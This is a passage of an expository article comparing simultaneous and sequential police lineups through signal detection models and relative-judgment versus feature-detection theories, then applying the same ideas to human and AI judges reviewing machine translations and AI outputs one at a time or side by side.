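Karen Amendola and Wixted interpreted the same trial differently. They had people with criminal justice experience rate the strength of the other evidence against each suspect in cases from one site, Austin, Texas. Suspects identified from simultaneous lineups faced stronger evidence than those identified from sequential lineups, which suggests that more of them were guilty. This only indirectly addresses the question that filler picks leave open. The comparison is valid only if the cases in both groups were equally strong before the lineups, and random assignment cannot guarantee that with cases from a single city.

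### How the Houston trial estimated guilt

In Houston, 348 witnesses to robberies saw either a simultaneous or a sequential lineup. Most of the robbers carried weapons, and most of the witnesses who identified someone picked a person of another race. The officers running the lineups did not know who the suspect was, and witnesses shown a sequential lineup saw every face. The percentages below come from counts in Wixted and Mickes (2025), *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*.

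| Witness's choice | Simultaneous (187 witnesses) | Sequential (161 witnesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect, with high confidence | 26% | 14% |
| Suspect, with less confidence | 10% | 15% |
| Filler | 26% | 35% |
| Nobody | 38% | 37% |

Here the sequential lineup produced more filler picks, the opposite of the result from the four jurisdictions. Researchers cannot turn the counts into a hit rate and a false-alarm rate because no one knows which suspects were guilty. Court verdicts cannot resolve this, because juries may convict based on the identification itself.

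Filler picks can be used to estimate how many of the identified suspects were innocent. In a fair lineup, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as they pick each of the five fillers. Witnesses picked fillers from 48 of the simultaneous lineups. Even if the suspect was innocent in all 48, we would expect only about ten innocent people (a fifth of 48) among the 68 suspects whom witnesses identified. The other 58 or so must have been guilty. By the same calculation, the 56 filler picks from sequential lineups imply that at most about 11 of the 46 identified suspects were innocent.

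Fitting a model that also uses the witnesses' confidence makes the estimate more exact. The model that Wixted and colleagues first applied to the Houston data in 2016 uses the two bell curves of signal detection theory, one for the familiarity of innocent faces and one for that of guilty faces. It assumes that a witness considers only the most familiar face in the lineup, picks it if its familiarity passes the criterion, and reports more confidence if it also passes a stricter one. For any given d′, set of criteria and share of guilty suspects, the model predicts how many witnesses will pick a suspect, a filler or nobody at each level of confidence. A computer then searches for the values whose predictions come closest to the actual counts.

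The model fit the data best with a d′ of 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. The criteria were similar enough to treat as equal, which means that witnesses were no more cautious with the sequential lineup. With these values, the model implies a false-alarm rate of about 8% in both formats and a hit rate of about 91% for simultaneous lineups and 70% for sequential ones.

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but there were so few witnesses that the true gap in d′ could be anything from about 0.1 to 1.7.

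Critics, including Steblay and Wells, have also questioned the assumption that the lineups were fair. If the innocent suspects often matched the witness's description better than the fillers did, they would have attracted more than their share of picks, and the model would have counted some of them as guilty. Wixted and colleagues had tested for this by giving the descriptions to 48 people who had seen no crime, and these people picked out the suspects no more often than chance. But suspects can stand out for other reasons. A witness may have seen the suspect's photograph on social media, or the police may have chosen him because he resembled a picture of the robber in the news.

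Wixted and Mickes therefore fitted a second model, in which innocent suspects can look more familiar than fillers. They first tested it on simulated lineups that they had made unfair, and it estimated the bias at 1.06 when the true value was 1.00. When they applied it to the Houston data, it found no bias and returned the original estimates. This is reassuring, but the simulation used 200,000 decisions and Houston had 348, so the model could have missed a moderate bias.

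### The same comparison with known guilt

A laboratory experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells, published in 2025, is a better test because it resembles the Houston trial in most respects, but the experimenters knew who was guilty. They recruited 6,230 people online and simulated viewing distances from 10 to 210 feet. The fillers matched the culprit's description, the participants knew that the culprit might not be there, and those who saw the faces one at a time saw all of them. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the words witnesses use to explain their choices reveal which choices are correct. One of them, Gary Wells, had helped invent the sequential lineup.

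The simultaneous lineup did better. From the published counts, participants identified the culprit in 64% of simultaneous lineups and 56% of sequential ones. The false-alarm rate, estimated as one-sixth of all picks from culprit-absent lineups, was 6.8% for simultaneous lineups and 7.0% for sequential ones. The simultaneous lineup therefore caught about eight more culprits in every hundred without increasing the risk to the innocent, so ranking the two procedures doesn't require a model.

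Fitting the Houston model to these data gives a d′ of 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. The difference of 0.27 is much smaller than the 0.90 estimated for Houston, but the large number of participants makes the estimate much more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.1.

Wixted and Mickes also used the experiment to check the method behind the Houston estimates. They merged the culprit-present and culprit-absent lineups, as if nobody knew who was guilty, and fitted the model again. The model gave a d′ of 2.15 for simultaneous lineups and 1.72 for sequential ones, close to the values from the full data. Its estimate of the share of suspects who were guilty was also close to the true figure. The method can therefore work without knowledge of guilt, at least when the lineups are fair.

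### Models that allow for the stopping rule

The strongest evidence against a simultaneous advantage comes from Kaesler and colleagues. Because a stopping rule can lower the hit rate and the ROC curve even when memory is equally good, they wrote a separate model for the sequential lineup, in which

hit rate = chance that the culprit's face passes the criterion × average chance that no earlier filler has passed it.

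If q is the chance that a filler fails to pass the criterion, the witness always sees a culprit in first place, sees one in second place with probability q, one in third place with probability q², and so on. With the estimates from their own experiment, q is about 0.92 and the average over six places is 0.82, so in this model the witness stops at somebody else before seeing almost one culprit in five. The culprit's face passes the criterion 67% of the time, so the predicted hit rate is 0.67 × 0.82, or 55%, fairly close to the 58% they observed.

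Kaesler and colleagues first applied their models to 22 older studies with 3,871 participants. Average d′ was 0.91 for simultaneous lineups and 0.99 for sequential ones, which is no real difference, but witnesses were clearly more cautious with sequential lineups. An earlier analysis of the same studies gave the same result using a model that ignored the stopping rule.

These studies were small, and many always put the culprit in one of the same few positions, so Kaesler and colleagues ran an experiment with 589 people. Each participant watched a short film of one of 16 similar-looking women and then saw a lineup drawn from the same 16, so that the result would not depend on one memorable face. Participants identified the culprit in 71% of simultaneous lineups and 58% of sequential ones. The estimated false-alarm rates were 9.5% for simultaneous lineups and 7.2% for sequential ones. In the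 models, d′ was almost equal for the two formats (1.83 simultaneous, 1.89 sequential), so the stopping rule and a stricter criterion explain the lower sequential rates.

The last analysis covered eight studies published since 2011, including the 2012 laboratory experiment that had found a simultaneous advantage. The average d′ was 1.23 for simultaneous lineups and 1.02 for sequential ones, again not a significant difference, and witnesses were equally cautious in both formats. Across all 36 comparisons, with 10,913 participants, d′ averaged 0.09 higher for simultaneous lineups. The median difference was 0.03, and individual results ranged widely on both sides of zero.

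Kaesler and colleagues conclude that format has close to zero effect on underlying discriminability, but they add that the effect may be too small for their methods to detect. Their experiment could not have ruled out a simultaneous advantage of 0.2, which is about the average in the newer studies and not far from the 0.27 in Ayala's much larger experiment.

The studies also tested two different kinds of sequential lineup.

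| Evidence | People | Sequential lineup | d′, simultaneous | d′, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 older studies | 3,871 | first "yes" is final | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Kaesler's experiment | 589 | first "yes" is final | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Eight later studies | 6,453 | first "yes" is final | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Houston trial | 348 | witness sees every face | 2.93 | 2.03 |
| Ayala's experiment | 6,230 | witness sees every face | 1.96 | 1.69 |

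(Only the two values within a row are comparable, because the crimes, distances and faces differed from study to study.)

The simultaneous lineup has a clear advantage only over sequential lineups in which witnesses saw every face. Kaesler and colleagues suggest this is because a witness who must look at all the faces before deciding has to keep more of them in mind than one who can stop at the first "yes", and those faces may interfere with the memory of the culprit.

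Results from British lineups fit this idea. In these lineups, the witness watches short videos of nine people, one after another, and must view the whole series twice before choosing. Travis Seale-Carlisle and Mickes found that this procedure produced a lower ROC curve than a simultaneous lineup. In five further experiments, Seale-Carlisle and colleagues varied the number of people, the number of viewings and the use of video or photographs to find out which feature caused the difference. Only the one-at-a-time presentation seemed to matter. It lowered the ROC curve in two experiments, but lowered the estimated d′ in only one of them.

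Other evidence suggests that the stopping rule is not the whole explanation. In 2019, Thomas Nyman and colleagues compared the formats using lineups of eight people and viewing distances of 5 to 40 metres. Their sequential lineup ended at the first "yes", but d′ was still higher for the simultaneous lineup. The difference between the studies in the table may be due as much to their size as to their rules.

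### Choosing between the formats

A police force that adopts the sequential lineup today would probably show witnesses every face, since that is how police usually run it. The evidence favours the simultaneous lineup over that version. In Ayala's experiment, the simultaneous lineup produced more correct identifications at the same rate of false ones, and the Houston trial also favours it. The main evidence for the sequential lineup is the four-jurisdiction trial, where it led to a lower rate of filler picks. Wixted and Mickes report that whenever laboratory studies have found a significant difference in discriminability, it has favoured the simultaneous lineup.

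The case for the sequential lineup is stronger when the first "yes" ends the procedure, because witnesses then tend to choose less often, which lowers the risk to innocent suspects. Police could lower that risk equally with a simultaneous lineup by disregarding hesitant identifications, as the 2012 experiments showed, and they would lose fewer culprits. But they would have to treat a suspect as unidentified after a witness had pointed to him, and a force that doubts it would do this might reasonably prefer a procedure that makes witnesses more cautious. That extra caution is not guaranteed, however, since it did not appear in the eight later studies that Kaesler and colleagues analysed.

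The sequential lineup may also work better when an innocent suspect resembles the culprit. In the older studies where experimenters had chosen such a suspect, d′ was 0.23 higher for the sequential lineup, while in the other older studies it was 0.09 higher for the simultaneous lineup. This difference could be due to chance, and the 2012 experiment with the edited photograph showed no such benefit.

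Official advisers have mostly declined to recommend either format. In 2014 the National Research Council considered the question unresolved and advised police to be careful about changing their procedures until the evidence was clearer. In 2020 Wells, Wixted and four colleagues wrote recommendations on eyewitness evidence for the American Psychology-Law Society. Wells and Wixted had disagreed about format, but they agreed on how police should choose fillers, instruct witnesses and record confidence. They also agreed that the officer who runs the lineup should not know which person is the suspect. They made no recommendation on whether to show the faces together or one at a time.

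## Why comparing helps and how it misleads

The dispute over lineup format is partly about what witnesses do with the other faces. Seeing the faces together may tempt a witness to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't there. It may also show the witness which features to ignore, making the culprit easier to recognise. Both could be true, because temptation would lower the witness's criterion for choosing and attention to the right features would raise discriminability.

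### Relative judgment and the missing photograph

Wells (1984), in *Psychology of Lineup Identifications*, proposed that witnesses tend to make relative judgments, picking whichever of the faces shown looks most like the culprit. Colloff, Wade and Strange liken such a witness to a student who answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option that looks most like the right answer. Some face is always the closest match, so a witness who judged only in this way would always choose someone. In an absolute judgment, the witness compares each face with memory and accepts it only if the match is good enough. Lindsay and Wells designed the sequential lineup to encourage absolute judgments, since a witness who sees faces one at a time, without knowing how many there are, can't tell whether a later face will be a closer match.

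Moreland (2015) explains in *Decision Processes in Eyewitness Identification* that this became the dominant theory of how witnesses decide, and that it implies comparing faces causes mistakes. In the theory's main test, published in 1993, Wells removed the culprit's photograph from a lineup without replacing it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, Wells and his colleagues staged a crime separately for each of 200 witnesses and told them all that the culprit might not be in the lineup. Half of them saw the full lineup and half saw only the five fillers. *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) gives the results for each face.

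| Witness's choice | Full lineup | Culprit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 3% | 6% |
| Face 2 | 13% | 38% |
| Face 3, the culprit | 54% | – |
| Face 4 | 3% | 12% |
| Face 5 | 3% | 7% |
| Face 6 | 3% | 5% |
| Nobody | 21% | 32% |

In the full lineup, 54% of witnesses picked the culprit and 21% chose nobody. If all of the 54% had recognised him, 75% of the similar witnesses who saw the lineup without his photograph should have chosen nobody. Only 32% did. Filler picks rose from 25% to 68%, and more than half of those picks were of face 2. By this reckoning, about four in five of the witnesses who identified the culprit would have identified somebody else in his absence.

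### The strongest match and the criterion

Ebbesen and Flowe object that a witness with an absolute standard can also choose a filler. Witnesses must have some standard even in simultaneous lineups, because they often choose nobody. Across 84 experiments with culprit-absent simultaneous lineups, about half of the adults chose nobody, on average. A witness could both compare lineup members and apply a standard by following the rule in the Houston model and identifying the best match only if it meets the standard.

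Suppose a witness's criterion is 1.0, measured in standard deviations above the average innocent face. The culprit's face scores 2.3 and the closest filler scores 1.2, so the witness picks the culprit. Without the culprit's photograph, the filler is the best match and still exceeds the same low criterion, so the witness picks the filler.

Wixted and Mickes estimated a criterion of 1.41 when they fitted this rule to Ayala's simultaneous lineups. About 92.1% of innocent faces score below that, so if the six scores are independent, the chance that all six innocent faces in a culprit-absent lineup score below it is 0.921⁶, or 61%. The other 39% of witnesses would choose somebody. In the experiment, 40% did (560 of the 1,383 who saw such a lineup). If nobody stands out, a sixth of the predicted choices would fall on the innocent suspect, giving a false-alarm rate of 6.5%.

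With the estimated d′ of 1.96, the rule also comes within about a percentage point of each result when the culprit is present. It also predicts what would happen if the experimenters removed the culprit's photograph.

| Simultaneous lineup | Culprit picked | Filler picked | Nobody picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present, observed | 64% | 15% | 20% |
| Culprit present, by the rule | 65% | 16% | 19% |
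| Culprit removed, by the rule | – | 34% | 66% |

Filler picks more than double in the last row, although every witness keeps to an absolute standard.

In Wells's experiment, the shift to fillers was larger than this rule can easily explain. If all the fillers are equally good likenesses, a criterion of 1.23 and a d′ of 1.56 reproduce the results for the full lineup. With those values, 56% of witnesses should have chosen nobody after the culprit was removed, but only 32% did. A single criterion shared by all witnesses therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the shift to fillers.

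Real witnesses surely differ in how strict they are, though. If most of the 21% who rejected the full lineup were strict, and most of the others would accept almost any likeness, then removing the culprit would add few rejections. The experiment can't distinguish witnesses who compare the faces with each other from witnesses with low standards. It does show that many witnesses would accept a poor match, which is dangerous for an innocent suspect in either case.

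The removal test is more informative when it is repeated in both formats. If showing faces one at a time prevents relative judgments, it should stop most witnesses from moving to a filler when the culprit is removed. *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy* reports such a test, using faces made with police composite software. Participants studied 12 faces for ten seconds each, then looked for them in 12 lineups. In the simultaneous format, they rejected 34% of lineups whether or not the studied face was there. In the sequential format, removing the face raised rejections only from 42% to 47%.

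As a share of the original hit rate, the increase in filler picks was 106% for simultaneous lineups and 84% for sequential ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2005, Steven Clark and Sherrie Davey also found similar shifts to fillers in the two formats. The test was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and people who take 12 lineups in a row may confuse the faces they are looking for. Even so, most of the shift to fillers still occurred when people saw the faces one at a time.

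Other evidence for relative judgment has the same weakness as the original removal experiment. In his 1984 experiment with 192 students, Wells showed some of them a lineup made up entirely of fillers before the real one. Students who picked someone from the filler lineup were more likely to make a false identification from the real one than those who had rejected it. But as Ebbesen and Flowe point out, people with a low criterion for choosing would behave the same way.

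Witnesses' accounts of how they chose are hard to interpret too. In 1994, David Dunning and Lisa Beth Stern found that witnesses who said they had eliminated faces by comparing them were wrong more often than those who said a face had popped out. A witness who remembers the culprit well has less need to eliminate anyone, so a poor memory could explain both the comparing and the errors.

### Learning which features to ignore

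*A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification* (Wixted and Mickes, 2014) starts from a gap in Wells's theory. Relative judgment explains why witnesses choose more readily from a simultaneous lineup, and Wells had accepted that it could be described as "a bias to choose someone from the lineup". But relative judgment does not explain why guilty and innocent suspects should be easier to tell apart in one format than in the other.

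Wixted and Mickes offer a reason, which they call the diagnostic feature-detection hypothesis. A feature is diagnostic if it helps to distinguish the culprit from innocent people. The idea comes from research on how people learn to tell similar things apart. Someone with no medical training doesn't know which details in an X-ray indicate a tumour and which also appear in healthy patients. In experiments, people often find the useful details more easily when they see similar things side by side. A 2007 study found the same for pairs of very similar faces made with morphing software.

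Suppose a man in his early twenties, with an oval face and small eyes, robs a shop, and the witness describes only his age to the police. The police then find a suspect of about that age and five fillers to match. Because the police chose everyone in the lineup by age, age can no longer help the witness tell the robber from an innocent man, though face shape and eye size still can. A witness who sees the suspect alone may count his age as evidence against him, but a witness who sees all six men together can tell that age is no help.

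The benefit of comparing is easy to calculate in a simple case where the witness scores each feature by how well it matches memory. The scores average 1 for people who have the culprit's feature and 0 for people who don't.

| Feature | Average score, guilty suspect | Average score, innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Early twenties | 1 | 1 |
| Oval face | 1 | 0 |
| Small eyes | 1 | 0 |
| Total with age | 3 | 1 |
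| Total without age | 2 | 0 |

The gap between guilty and innocent is two points with or without age. But scores for age still vary, since one man looks 21 and another looks 25, and this variation blurs the total. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the scores are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, with age and √2, or 1.41, without it. Dividing the gap by these gives a d′ of 1.15 for a witness who counts age and 1.41 for one who ignores it. (Wixted and Mickes assume that scores vary more for features that match the culprit's. Their values would lower both results, to 0.98 and 1.25.)

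The same process can mislead a witness when the fillers don't share the features in the description. In Uriah Courtney's lineup, comparing the photographs would have made his goatee seem useful for identifying the culprit, even though it showed only that he fitted the description. Comparing can also mislead when an innocent suspect resembles the culprit by chance. If he is the only one in the lineup with small eyes like the culprit's, a witness who rightly ignores age will give the eyes more weight.

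### What the two theories predict

If witnesses make relative judgments mainly when they see the faces together, they should choose someone more often from simultaneous lineups. They did in the older experiments, but not in the Houston trial or in Ayala's experiment, where witnesses saw every face in both formats.

Witnesses do worse with a showup, where they have nobody to compare the suspect with, than with a lineup. If absolute judgments were also more accurate, showups should work very well. Clark averaged 15 comparisons and found that witnesses identified 43% of guilty suspects and 11% of innocent ones from lineups, against 41% and 18% from showups. Feature detection could explain the difference, but so could the showup's suggestiveness and its lack of fillers.

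Feature-detection theory predicts a higher d′ for simultaneous lineups than for sequential ones. Kaesler and colleagues tested this and found no reliable difference, but Ayala's much larger experiment found a small one in the predicted direction. The theory also predicts that witnesses should improve during a sequential lineup, because each new face helps them see which features are common. Brent Wilson and colleagues found that discriminability was indeed higher when the culprit appeared in positions two to six than when he appeared first.

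Kaesler and colleagues checked this in their own data by treating the first face of each sequential lineup as a showup. They estimated a d′ of 1.58 for the first face and 1.98 for the simultaneous lineup. But the culprit came first for only 28 participants, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

ROC curves can show that one lineup procedure works better than another, but they reveal little about which rule witnesses follow to reach their decisions. In *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, Rotello and Chen simulated witnesses who picked the strongest match if it passed a criterion, and others who also required it to beat the next-best face by a small margin. The two rules produced almost identical curves.

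The ensemble model also combines the two theories. The witness compares the best match with the average of the other faces and identifies it only if the gap is large enough. The judgment is relative, but it includes a criterion, so the witness can still choose nobody. Comparing helps because anything that makes all six faces look equally familiar, such as a shared age, raises both the best match and the average and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The model fitted the simultaneous lineups in Kaesler and colleagues' experiment well, but the simpler strongest-match rule also gave an acceptable fit.

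### When the faces come one at a time

In a sequential lineup with a stopping rule, a witness may pick a filler before the culprit appears. Ebbesen and Flowe simulated lineups with the culprit in each of the six positions and found that his position could matter a lot. The formula that Kaesler and colleagues use for such lineups gives the following hit rates for a d′ of 1.

| Criterion | Culprit shown first | Culprit shown last | Average over six positions |
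|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any face | 100% | 0% | 17% |
| 0 | 84% | 3% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 11% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 21% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 22% | 26% |

As the criterion rises, the average hit rate increases at first, because fewer witnesses end the lineup by picking a filler before they see the culprit. It then falls, because the culprit's face fails to meet the criterion more often. Rotello and Chen found the same reversal in their simulations, where the ROC curve bent downwards once witnesses became too lenient. Urging a lenient witness to be stricter could therefore help catch a culprit shown last but make it easier to miss one shown first.

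Position also mattered in the experiments with composite faces. When the fillers shared a feature with the studied face, participants picked the suspect in 48% of sequential lineups if he appeared in the first three positions and 36% if he appeared in the last three. When the fillers were less similar, the rates were 24% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The criterion may also change during the lineup. A witness may hold out for a better match at the start and become less demanding as fewer faces remain. Clark and Davey found evidence of this in lineups where only one filler looked much like the culprit. Witnesses picked that filler more often when he appeared fourth than when he appeared second, perhaps because the poor matches before him had led them to lower their standards. The experiments with composite faces also suggest that the criterion changes. Participants chose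 someone from 62% of sequential lineups when the fillers were less similar to the studied face, and from 54% when they were more similar. With a fixed criterion, they should have chosen less often when the fillers were less similar.

Even a late change in the criterion can have a large effect. Suppose a witness keeps the criterion at 1.5 for five faces and drops it to 0.5 for the last, again with a d′ of 1. The witness then identifies a culprit in last place 49% of the time, up from 22% with a constant criterion, and an innocent suspect in last place 22% of the time, up from 5%.

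## Showing AI outputs one at a time or side by side

A reviewer who only compares outputs with each other will always find a best and a worst. When asked which output is flawed, this reviewer will flag the worst even if every output is sound, which is a false alarm. The reviewer will also miss flaws when asked to pick the best output from a set in which all are flawed, because they will accept one anyway.

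Suppose the online shop's agent writes four versions of every fix, and each version has the same independent chance of being flawed. A reviewer who only compares the versions with each other is then certain to go wrong in the following share of cases.

| Chance that a version is flawed | "Which is flawed?" (all four are sound) | "Which is best?" (all four are flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 0.01% |
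| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 41% |

When flaws are rare, asking reviewers to pick the flawed version is by far the more dangerous question. But the last column is too optimistic, because versions from one agent tend to share mistakes. If the agent misunderstands one complaint in twenty and therefore gets all four versions wrong, at least 5% of the sets contain nothing worth installing. Mixed sets are also a problem, because if two of the four versions are flawed, a reviewer who names the worst one still misses the other.

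A reviewer can avoid these errors by judging each output against a fixed standard, with the freedom to answer "none". It is still unclear whether seeing other outputs on the screen makes that standard easier or harder to apply, since the theories about witnesses allow for both.

### Translators who saw one version or two

Hugging Face and OpenAI have built interfaces that show AI outputs side by side for auditing. *Seeing Twice* (2025) reports on fifteen users of such a tool for image generators and states that researchers still know little about how the layout affects an audit. The closest human experiment comes from machine translation, where people check for errors professionally.

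Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators evaluate machine-translated news in three conditions. Eight judged Chinese-to-English translations and ten judged English-to-German. In the first condition, they saw a single translation and marked its errors by highlighting the faulty words, naming the type of error and calling it major or minor. In the second, they saw two translations of the same text by different systems and marked the errors in both. In the third, they saw two translations and only rated which was better. The same three translators judged each translation in all three conditions, and the researchers paired systems of similar quality so that the differences would be hard to see.

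Two systems often make the same mistake in the same sentence, and a careful translator should mark it in both. Song and colleagues measured how often this happened.

| Translations containing the same error | Marked consistently when judged singly | Marked consistently when judged in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, on the same screen | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| English to German, on the same screen | 45.1% | 78.7% |
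| Chinese to English, on different screens | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English to German, on different screens | 45.6% | 63.5% |

The first two rows show a large improvement in consistency. The last two show that consistency also rose, by about half as much, between translations that never appeared together. Song and colleagues suggest that working on pairs sharpened the translators' standards in general. However, they had collected the single judgments in 2023, for another purpose, and the paired judgments in 2024, so the translators might have become more consistent in any format just from an extra year's experience. The other half of the improvement is harder to explain by experience, since it appeared only when both translations were on the screen.

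Translators' agreement about which translation was better rose less. Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) went from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. Song and colleagues do not regard these increases as significant. Agreement was only 0.24 in both cases when translators rated pairs without marking errors, so any benefit may depend on requiring them to mark errors.

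Seeing outputs side by side may also have helped the translators notice more errors. In the Chinese-to-English translations, they marked more major errors of meaning when they saw outputs this way, partly because they reclassified some errors they had earlier called problems of style or terminology. But when the researchers read 50 segments from one system, they found many errors of meaning that the translators had marked side by side and had not marked at all when they saw outputs one at a time. In the English-to-German translations, the mix of errors stayed much the same.

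The experiment cannot show that pairs made the translators more accurate. Nobody had planted errors or independently established where they were, so the results give no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′. A translator who objects to the same correct idiom in both columns is perfectly consistent but raises two false alarms, and an error the translator overlooks in both columns does not enter the measure.

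### Whether people find more errors in pairs

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a hit rate by scoring reviewers against the marks of professional linguists. The reviewers were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation. They checked translations from English, either one at a time or with another translation of the same text in view.

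| Result | One translation | Two translations |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' errors that reviewers found | 31.8% | 39.3% |
| Serious errors that reviewers found | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Reviewers' marks that matched an expert's | 46.4% | 47.1% |
| Pairs in which reviewers ranked the better translation higher | 65.0% | 68.0% |

Reviewers who saw a second translation found more errors, and about the same share of their marks were right. If they had only become more willing to mark errors, that share would have fallen, for the same reason that the diagnosticity ratio falls when witnesses choose more freely. The second translation therefore seems to have helped them tell errors from sound text, though they also made about a fifth more marks that didn't match any expert's.

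This is the best evidence that comparing AI outputs helps people locate errors. Its weakness is that reviewers were scored against errors marked by experts who had themselves worked with two translations in view, so the scoring may favour reviewers who did the same. The experts also disagreed with each other, and one typically found only 47% of the errors that another had marked.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change in layout in *Contrastive ESA* and got a different result. Professional translators checked English-to-Japanese translations shown one, two, three or four at a time, marking errors and scoring each translation from 0 to 100.

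| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Average difference between two translators' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 1.9 | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 1.3 | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 1.5 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 1.6 | 19.0 points |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which cut the time by 31% and gave the closest agreement. But the translators also marked about a fifth fewer errors than when they saw one translation at a time. Without a set of known errors to check against, we can't tell whether they missed more errors or raised fewer false alarms. In the Russian test, reviewers found more errors when they saw outputs in pairs, but saved only about 5% of their time. Perhaps people can use a comparison either to search more thoroughly or to finish sooner, but the two experiments differed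 in too many other ways to settle this.

The scores also rose, from an average of 73 with one translation on the screen to 77 with three, across the ten sources of translations (nine AI systems and a human translator). The weakest system gained more than most, scoring 58 with one translation on the screen, 68.7 with two and 64.5 with three. On the scale the translators used, a translation scoring 45 to 60 needs substantial revision, and one scoring 65 to 80 needs light proofreading. A team that accepted any system averaging 65 or more would have rejected this one after single review and accepted it after review in pairs.

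A translation scored about half a point lower, on average, when a better one was on the same screen, so strong neighbours do not explain the general rise in scores. Zouhar and colleagues consider the drop too small to matter for ranking systems, especially when translations are grouped at random. The general rise is the bigger problem for a team with a fixed threshold.

### Single scores and forced choices by AI judges

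Most other comparisons of the two formats used AI models as judges, so their results are directly relevant to automated review, but people may behave differently. Popov and colleagues tested both people and AI judges and found opposite effects. The AI judges marked fewer errors when they saw two translations together than when they saw one, but a larger share of their marks were right. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, found 32.5% of the errors experts had marked when it saw translations in pairs and 38.9% when it saw them singly. Of its own marks, 53.7% matched an expert's in pairs and 49.1% singly. It also ranked the two translations more accurately when it saw them together. A team using such a judge would find more errors with single review and rank translations better with paired review.

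Paired review helps most clearly when an AI judge's scores are too coarse to separate two outputs. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 pairs of AI assistant replies for *PERSEVALBENCH*. In each pair, one reply correctly used what the assistant knew about the user, and the other misused it. In one case, a user who had insisted on an online degree later accepted a course taught partly in person, but the flawed reply still recommended only online courses.

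When five AI judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, they scored the correct reply higher than the flawed one in 63% of pairs, the two equally in 36%, and the flawed one higher in about 1%. When they saw both replies and had to choose the more appropriate one, they chose correctly in 89% of pairs.

Much of that gap comes from the rules of the task. If the judges had broken every tie with a coin toss, they would have picked the correct reply in 81% of pairs using their single scores. A forced choice is also easier than a yes-or-no verdict, because the reviewer doesn't need a criterion. Ana, whose d′ is 1.5, would pick the flawed output in 86% of pairs.

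Liu and colleagues also asked the judges for a separate verdict on each reply, and published the results for four of the judges. The formula for d′ gives about 1.5 for three of them and 1.1 for the fourth. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because the scoring gave no credit to a judge that noticed a problem but misdescribed it. Judges with a d′ of 1.5 should do almost as well on pairs as these judges did, even if seeing the replies together doesn't help them. The jump from 63% to 89% is therefore weak evidence that comparison improves discriminability.

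Every pair also contained exactly one flawed reply, which is like telling a witness that the culprit is in the lineup. Liu and colleagues warn that a judge reviewing a single reply in real use has no second reply to compare it with.

A forced choice can create a difference between two equally good outputs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. When the models scored the answers separately, the average difference within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. When they saw both answers together, they still usually named a winner, but on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that question, and on the least consistent question 56% did. The study is small, and both models are well behind today's best.

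In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers an AI judge preferred, then rewrote the other answer to be wordier or to sound more confident or flattering, without improving its substance. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two side by side, and in 9% when it scored them separately. All four judges, which were older models from Meta and Alibaba, showed this pattern.

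The researchers also built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. The judges gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they saw them together, even though the instructions allowed ties. The equal scores were correct here, but in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, equal scores hid a real flaw. Coarse single scores may resist distraction partly because they reflect few differences of any kind between answers.

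The human translators, by contrast, produced more ties when they worked on two translations together. Their error totals were equal for only about 7% of pairs when they marked each translation separately, compared with 17% for Chinese to English and 12% for English to German when they marked both together. Song and colleagues think that inconsistent marking had created false differences between equally good translations. Showing outputs in pairs can therefore make a reviewer more or less decisive, depending on how fine-grained and how noisy the single judgments were.

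### Choosing the best of several answers

Many AI systems generate several answers to a request and let a judge pick one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 requests with four answers each. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer separately, and Landesberg compared its favourites with stored quality ratings. The measure of success was

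share of the possible gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice),

where each term is the average quality of the chosen answers.

The judge captured 21% of the possible gain from picking the best of four answers instead of a random one. If the answers had qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice would average 0.74 and a perfect one would get 0.90, so a judge that captured 21% of the gain would average about 0.78. GPT-5 found the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

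The usual check would have missed this. Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, which many teams would find acceptable. Most of that correlation came from agreement about which requests tended to get good or bad answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same request. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. The weakness varies with the model. On a smaller sample of 500 requests, the later GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the gain, while Meta's Llama 3.3 captured 19%.

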